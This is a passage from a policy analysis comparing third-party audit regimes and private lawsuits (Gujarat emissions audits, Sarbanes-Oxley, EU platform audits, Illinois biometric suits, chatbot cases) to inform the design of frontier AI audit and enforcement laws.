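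3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual chimney emissions. The table gives the results for soot and other airborne particles.

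| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: readings above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: readings just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: readings just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors evidently invented results just below the limit so that the plants would seem to comply without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share to about 5%.

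In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. As in the inspection experiment, the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these extreme polluters, so honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

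The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They could not tell which of the four changes mattered most because they introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, so the bonus probably helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Better auditors also could not solve the problem of missing audits, which roughly 30% of plants in both groups never filed.

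Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors a general rule in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.

### Financial auditors before and after public inspection

American financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest and a longer record. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company whose accounts were wrong by about $11 billion. At the time, audit firms largely supervised themselves by reviewing one another's work.

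The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it had independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers, though the company still pays. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

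Several studies suggest that the inspections helped.

- More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act, and Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that they had tended to do worse work than the firms that stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business.
- Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not, in a 2016 paper on foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.
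- Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned inspections at random and Sarbanes-Oxley changed many other things at the same time. Lamoreaux's comparison is the most convincing of the three, since both groups of auditors audited companies subject to American securities rules.

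Inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure was 20% at the four largest firms. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better.

Re-checks also have to be a surprise. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its partners then revisited some of those audits to improve the paperwork. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. An AI regulator would face the same danger if its staff could move straight to the firms they had been inspecting.

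*The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, a forum post about the June 2026 House draft, compares AI audits with one part of the Sarbanes-Oxley system. Managers design their company's financial controls, and the auditor tests whether the controls are sound and whether staff follow them. Auditing a safety framework is more like this than like checking a bank balance. DeFond and Lennox (2017) also studied these control audits and found that auditors issued unfavourable opinions more often after inspectors had criticised their work.

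### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with AI tools to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. In practice each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one with nothing to audit.

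In almost all the published audits, every group's selection rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's, which is a common rule of thumb for fairness. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law didn't cover the tool, and published nothing.

The city did little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its compliance checks. The city's consumer department found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the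 right department. The penalties are small, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

Frontier developers would find it harder to disappear in this way. There are only a few of them, their revenue and computing power decide whether the law applies, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have registered. A journalist could quickly notice if one failed to publish an audit. But a developer could still replace an auditor before it finished an unfavourable report, and SB 315 does not require the developer to explain why.

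### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because its auditors judge how well a technology company manages risk. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designated the first 19 such services in April 2023, and the first audit reports came out in late 2024.

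Most of the work went to large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used a specialist firm, Holistic AI. EY was already auditing the financial accounts of both Meta and Google's parent company, so it had more business to lose than just the platform audits. The act restricts consulting work for the same client but does not ban a firm from auditing both a client's platforms and its financial accounts.

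Many of the auditors' reports on their clients contained at least one negative finding, which under the EU's rules is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform then has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must justify rejecting any of them. The platform can redact the public version, but must send the complete report to the Commission.

The auditors had more trouble with the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections, which is the platform duty most like a frontier developer's. The act doesn't say how much reduction is enough, and auditors can use benchmarks supplied by the platform itself. This makes it much easier to establish that a company assessed its risks than that it assessed them correctly. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating,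 which left gaps on some of the most serious questions.

These reports suggest that large firms will criticise a powerful client when a rule is clear. They provide little evidence about whether the same firms would tell a client that its whole approach to risk was inadequate.

### Boeing's own inspectors

American law also lets a regulator delegate some of its checks to employees of the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises staff at aircraft makers to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees around the time the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. By late 2016, the agency had delegated about nine-tenths of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing.

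The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

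A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation should continue. The FAA needs manufacturers' expertise, and American airliners had an excellent safety record under this system. But Boeing's case shows that giving employees government authority does not make them independent of the company, at least when the supervising office is too small to re-check much of their work. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual representatives at large manufacturers and banned companies from interfering with them.

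An outside auditor has more freedom than Boeing's inspectors because it can lose one client without losing all its income, but it has less freedom if that client provides a large share of the income. Representative Daniel Didech, SB 315's sponsor in the Illinois House, said that both "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms could do the audits, according to Rewind 93.5. A boutique with two frontier developers as clients might lose half its revenue by offending one. A large accounting firm could survive the loss more easily, but might hope to sell the developer other services.

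### How the AI audit designs score

Five features seem to matter in these cases: who chooses the auditor, who pays, whether anyone rechecks the work, whether officials see the full report, and whether there is a detailed standard to audit against. In the table, "partly" under choice of auditor means that the company chooses from options limited by someone else, or that its independent directors choose.

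| | Outsider chooses the auditor | Outsider pays | Someone re-checks the work | Officials can see the full report | Detailed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Gujarat, new system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US financial audits | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU platform audits | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | No | No | No |
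| New York verification bill, from 2029 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

SB 315 scores worse than the Gujarat system that produced so many false reports. Illinois's auditors may be more honest, because a few closely watched audits would be harder to fake than hundreds of obscure ones. SB 315 also requires auditors to list their staff, methods and conflicts of interest in the report. These disclosures help readers spot a careless audit, but they don't make the auditor less dependent on its client.

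The licensed-examiner proposals do better, mainly because an official could revoke a bad auditor's license. Under the U.S. House bill, the under secretary could also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. This power is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks, but the bill doesn't require the under secretary to use it or require a different firm to do the second assessment.

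One version of California's SB 813 goes furthest on standards. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would create a state commission to publish the criteria AI auditors must use and the procedures for suspending an auditor's registration. The New York State Senate bill would have the state's AI office update its rules for verifiers as scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes.

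None of the proposals in the table would stop developers from paying their auditors directly. An opinion article in Accounting Today argues that AI examiners should instead be paid from a pool that all the companies fund. The results from Gujarat support this, but pooled payment may not be essential, since financial audits apparently improved under public inspection even though companies still paid their auditors. If a legislature made only one change, regular surprise re-checks would probably be the best choice. Duflo and colleagues would expect less from re-checks alone, because a company that can pick its auditor will still look for a lenient one.

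### Why a safety framework is harder to audit

Researchers in Gujarat could prove that auditors were lying because a second team could repeat the measurement ten days later, with the same instrument in the same chimney. An AI developer may have changed its model or safeguards by then, so it would need to keep a copy of each audited model, with its safeguards and test settings, for someone else to repeat the audit.

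A re-check also needs an agreed limit. In Gujarat the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but there is no comparable number for judging whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse are good enough. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of licensed assessors, concedes that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's regulatory proposals for describing the preemption of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions the system would need.

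The lack of a standard also makes bias harder to detect. If an auditor approves weak safeguards, it may be protecting its client or may sincerely believe they are adequate, and rechecking its work would not show which. In finance, bankruptcies or corrected accounts eventually expose many bad audits. Frontier AI catastrophes will probably be so rare that an incompetent auditor could work for years undetected.

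Compliance audits largely avoid these problems, so Illinois could copy Gujarat's re-checks for the audits it already requires. Because there are fewer than ten developers, the state could afford to have a second firm repeat part of every audit.

Central payment would also be fairly easy to arrange. SB 315 already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so legislators could let the emergency management agency add the cost of audits to that charge and pay the auditors itself. The agency could also assign auditors to developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a complicated client, as it would here. Political appointees might send friendly auditors to favoured companies, which is a good reason to choose at random from qualified auditors.

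## What private suits have added to public enforcement

Private claimants can sue even when an auditor stays silent and officials do nothing. In other fields, their suits have sometimes changed what companies do years before the government acted, although lawyers have also used them to collect money over violations that did little harm. The closest thing to a natural comparison is between Illinois and Texas, which both passed laws on biometric data (such as fingerprints and face scans) in the late 2000s, but only Illinois let individuals sue.

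### Fingerprints and faces in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect biometric data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for their actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

In 2014, a 14-year-old on a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park scanned his thumb to get a season pass. His mother sued because the park had not given notice or obtained consent, as Illinois's biometric privacy law requires, but she did not claim any other harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation alone was enough to sue. The court reasoned that making people wait for an injury would defeat the law's purpose, because private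 suits were its only means of enforcement and nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. Supporters of frontier AI laws make much the same argument about irreversible disasters.

Four years later, the same court heard the case of an employee of the hamburger chain White Castle who had sued over repeated finger scans at work. It ruled four to three that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported. The dissenting judges argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. According to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), the majority suggested that the legislature reconsider the damages. The majority also left trial courts free to award less than the maximum, Inside Class Actions (2023) noted.

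White Castle settled for $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of what it had estimated it could owe. Mealey's *Judge Gives Initial Nod To $9.4M White Castle Finger Scan Class Action* (2024) put the payment at about $968 per worker.

The legislature responded in August 2024 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, which allows a person only one recovery when a company repeatedly collects their data in the same way. For 9,500 workers, that would limit the fixed damages for collecting scans to $9.5 million if the company was negligent and $47.5 million if it was reckless. A federal appeals court held in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were pending when it passed, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Illinois got rid of the absurd totals without abolishing private suits, which suggests that legislators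 can prevent runaway damages fairly easily if they define a violation carefully from the start.

The largest Illinois case began in 2015, when users sued Facebook over Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognised faces in users' photos. The judge rejected the first settlement, partly because it didn't seem to make Facebook change much. Facebook then raised its offer by $100 million to $650 million and agreed to turn face recognition off by default. It also had to delete class members' stored face data unless they expressly consented to its use. A Facebook manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's 2021 approval order in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*.

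About 22% of the people eligible for money claimed it, compared with 4% to 9% in a typical consumer case. Each claimant would get at least $345, about a third of the statutory minimum for one violation.

### The attorney general's route in Texas

Texas's law allows much larger penalties, but only the attorney general can seek them. In February 2022, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same feature, with help from two private law firms. The Texas Attorney General's announcement describes the case as the first under the 2009 statute, and the Texas Lawbook notes that it came shortly after the Illinois settlement.

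Meta settled with Texas in 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), Meta must tell the attorney general about activities that may fall under the biometric law, and the two sides then have 60 days to try to resolve any objection. Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion the next year, but that settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing. A Google spokesperson said the settlement required no product changes (Pitas and Hals, 2025, *Texas secures $1.38 billion settlement with Google over data privacy*).

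| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People whose data a company took unlawfully | The attorney general |
| Fixed damages or penalty | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, usually once per person since 2024 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Suit over Facebook's face recognition | 2015 | 2022 |
| Result | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Required changes | Face recognition off by default; stored face data deleted without consent | Notice of biometric activities; 60 days to resolve objections |

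### What the two routes changed

Facebook changed its conduct before Texas sued. In 2019 it made face recognition opt-in, which JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) attributes to the Illinois suit and other privacy concerns. In November 2021 it announced it would end the feature and delete more than a billion face templates. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas for allegedly violating biometric privacy* (2024) quotes the company as citing public concerns and the lack of clear rules.

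Texas therefore won more than twice as much money over a feature that no longer existed. Its lawsuit still had some effect on Meta's products. In May 2022, Meta switched off some augmented reality filters in Texas and Illinois, saying it wanted to avoid meritless litigation. The prospect of a similar case may also have made other companies more careful, although nobody has measured that.

Illinois's private suits probably contributed to Facebook's changes, but other enforcers were active too. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook also restricted its use of face recognition. An audit by Ireland's data protection regulator had led Facebook to turn off Tag Suggestions for European users in 2012, years before the Illinois plaintiffs achieved the same change, though the regulator was later very slow to decide other cases against the company.

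The comparison can't show what would have happened in Texas without the private suit in Illinois. Facebook changed its settings worldwide, so Texans benefited from a lawsuit they could not have brought themselves, and Paxton could copy a case that private lawyers had already developed. Two states are also too few to separate the effect of private suits from the priorities of a particular attorney general. A better test would compare how many ordinary employers in each state obtain consent for fingerprint scans, but the settlements don't show this.

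Some companies responded to Illinois's law by keeping products out of the state. Sony, for example, did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces. A frontier developer could also withhold a model from a state that allowed private suits, but people elsewhere could still use the model to harm that state's residents.

### Citizen suits over water pollution

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets any affected person ask a federal court to stop illegal pollution and impose a penalty, but the penalty goes to the US Treasury. Successful claimants can recover their legal costs. Claimants must normally warn the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 60 days before suing, which gives the polluter time to comply and officials time to bring their own case.

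Congress expected ordinary citizens to sue, but most private enforcement comes from campaign groups. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) found that groups that each sent at least 50 warning letters from 2003 to 2012 accounted for more than a third of all letters sent in that period. Courts rarely decide more than 20 citizen suits a year, while the EPA reported an average of 255 settlements a year between 2000 and 2005. Citizen suits are therefore a fairly small addition to public enforcement, even if some polluters comply after receiving a letter.

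Senator Philip Hart, who supported the provision, hoped that citizens would act where officials did not. Gardner found that campaign groups were less likely to sue where the EPA had done little enforcement, apparently because they rely on evidence the agency has already gathered. They also avoided conservative courts. Polluted states such as Louisiana and Indiana had relatively few suits, while California and Washington had more than their pollution would predict.

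Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tested whether citizen suits replace government action or add to it. They used differences between courts to try to isolate the effect of the suits, because dirty rivers attract both campaigners and inspectors, which would make a simple comparison of places with many and few suits misleading. They found that the suits increased government monitoring but significantly reduced government penalties.

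That result is good for AI safety if the main problem is that officials know too little. A watchdog's lawsuit might make an attorney general look more closely at a developer. But the attorney general might instead leave the case to the watchdog, and a small nonprofit's settlement would be a poor substitute for a well-funded state lawsuit. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the attorney general join the case and requiring a judge to approve any settlement.

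Water pollution is easier to prove than a bad safety decision. Factories must regularly report what they discharge, and their permits often set numerical limits, so a campaigner can find violations by comparing the two. Under California's SB 53, the campaigner would instead have a framework with vague promises and a report written by the developer.

Critics complain that lawyers bring these cases for the fees. The National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes a few groups and even fewer law firms that repeatedly sue California businesses over stormwater. Repeated suits are not necessarily abusive, because experienced campaigners can find real violations more cheaply. The complaint is stronger when a settlement pays the lawyers but doesn't make the water cleaner.

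### Insiders who sue for the government

Employees know about violations that campaigners cannot see. The False Claims Act, first passed in 1863, lets them sue companies that defraud the federal government and gives them part of the money the government recovers.

1. The whistleblower files the lawsuit in secret and gives the Justice Department the evidence.
2. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and often gets extensions lasting years.
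3. If it takes over the case and wins, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money.
4. If it declines, the whistleblower can usually continue alone for 25% to 30%, although the department can still ask the court to dismiss the case.

The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act for the year to September 2025, the latest annual figure and a record. Whistleblowers started the cases that produced more than $5.3 billion of that, or about 78%, and filed a record 1,297 new suits during the year. The totals include court judgments that companies can appeal, so the government may not collect all the money.

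These recoveries do not prove that the suits prevented fraud, because a higher total could mean there was more fraud to find. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis examined Medicare spending on particular treatments before and after whistleblower cases. He estimated that cases with $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by discouraging similar claims. He studied successful cases, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less.

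The act might already apply to some frontier developers. If a company sold the government a model on the condition that two laboratories had tested it, but billed for the model after using only one, an engineer could sue. The engineer would have to show that the company knew its claim was false and that the missing test mattered to the government's decision to pay. The act would not apply if the company skipped the same test on a model it sold only to the public, because it would not have cheated the government out of any money.

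In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that these suits are unconstitutional because whistleblowers exercise the power of federal officers without being properly appointed. Other courts have upheld them. The objection concerns federal appointments, so it would not prevent a state from allowing similar suits to enforce its own AI law.

### Families' suits against chatbot companies

AI companies themselves have faced private suits mostly over chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families later filed suits. The companies often announced changes within days of a major case.

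| Date | Lawsuits and other pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | The same day, it announces more protection for minors and describes a recently added suicide prevention message |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his suicide | The same day, it promises parental controls, which it launches in late September |
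| September and October 2025 | More families sue Character.AI; the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry; California passes a law on companion chatbots | It announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, effective in late November |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits and the publicity around them sped up the changes. The companies had probably been working on some of these measures already, since three days is too short to design a new model for teenagers. The effect of a lawsuit is also hard to separate from that of the newspaper stories about it. Character.AI's most drastic measure was its ban on open-ended chats, but legislators and regulators were also pressing the company at the time.

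An announcement also doesn't show that children became safer. A *Washington Post* columnist got around OpenAI's parental controls within minutes, and the companies have not published before-and-after evidence of fewer injuries.

Families sued before most state officials did, so private claimants took on the legal risk first, as they had with Facebook. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, more than a year after the Garcia suit. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other states followed that October.

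The public learned less than it might have from the Character.AI cases. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the product was defective, and much of the internal evidence stayed private.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism reported that the company, once valued at more than $1 billion, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The public evidence does not show whether the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, or how much other possible causes, such as high costs, a loss of users or a loss of investor funding, contributed.

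Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes people with unpaid claims share its remaining assets with other creditors. In early December, a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That sum would cover only a small part of the claims if many families had serious ones. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, so public officials were still needed to protect millions of users who had not sued.

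### When there is no plaintiff yet

Most of these successes came after many people had experienced the same violation or somebody had died. Illinois users could see that Facebook had recognised their faces, and Raine's parents could read his conversations with ChatGPT. If a developer skips testing whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, nobody gets a similar clue, so waiting for an injured plaintiff is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

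Even after a disaster, the developer may be unable to pay damages. On a much smaller scale, the face recognition company Clearview AI lacked the cash to settle a class action over the billions of photos it had collected. In 2025 a judge approved a deal that instead gave the class a 23% stake in the company, so the people who objected to Clearview's business would get more money if it grew.

Private suits may still help with smaller warnings, because officials can use the evidence that a hacked company's lawyers obtain. Private plaintiffs can also use officials' findings. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the clothing company Under Armour $9 million for misleading investors. Investors used the SEC's findings to revive a lawsuit that a court had dismissed, and won a $434 million settlement. *Redundant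 Public-Private Enforcement* defends this kind of overlap on the ground that public and private cases can complement each other.

### Which limited forms answer the objections

Suits that seek only court orders would avoid White Castle's problem, because there would be no fixed sum to multiply by millions of users. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview this way under Illinois's law, asking for an order and legal costs but no damages. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses across the United States.

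California's experience shows that private suits can be abused even when claimants cannot get damages. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, though not for damages. Some lawyers sued thousands of small businesses, such as garages and nail salons, over minor violations and offered to drop the suits for a few thousand dollars. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property, a requirement that may now defeat the four nonprofits suing AI companies. A right to enforce safety frameworks should therefore cover only serious violations.

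If plaintiffs had to notify the attorney general before suing, the state could take over a strong case or object to a weak one. California already has a similar rule in labour law, where employees must notify a state agency before suing for penalties on the state's behalf. The agency receives thousands of notices a year and has investigated only a tiny share, but an attorney general overseeing fewer than ten large developers could read every notice. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, argued for giving agencies a larger role in regulating private suits. An AI office could take that role by listing which violations are serious enough for a private case.

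Sixty days is too long to wait before suing when a dangerous model is about to go on sale. The Clean Water Act lets people sue immediately after giving notice if a polluter breaks the Act's standards for toxic substances, and an AI law could allow the same when a release is imminent.

A watchdog would also find it easier to sue under a state law than a federal one. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. In a 1992 case about endangered animals, the Supreme Court ruled that conservationists who hoped to visit the animals' habitats "some day" could not sue without definite plans to go. A nonprofit worried about a future epidemic would have a similar problem. California's courts are not bound by that rule, so a federal law that replaced state enforcement with citizen suits might give watchdogs a right that few could use.

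Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act avoid the difficulty because they sue over the government's loss and receive a share of its claim. Rewards also bring forward the people most likely to know about a missing test. But the rewards would have to be much larger than current AI penalties allow. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. A single SB 53 violation would not qualify because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million. Even without the threshold, the largest reward would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior engineer at a frontier developer earns in a year.

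A state could pay employees who report violations a guaranteed reward instead of a share of the damages. The reward would come from fees on large developers and depend on how serious the violation was. That would encourage an engineer to report a skipped test before anyone was hurt, when there would be no damages to share. Some employees might hold back a problem until it became serious enough to earn a large reward. The state could reduce that risk by paying more for early reports, and it could protect sensitive details by receiving the evidence in secret, as federal courts do in fraud cases. If the attorney general then declined to act, the engineer should be able to ask a judge to order the test.
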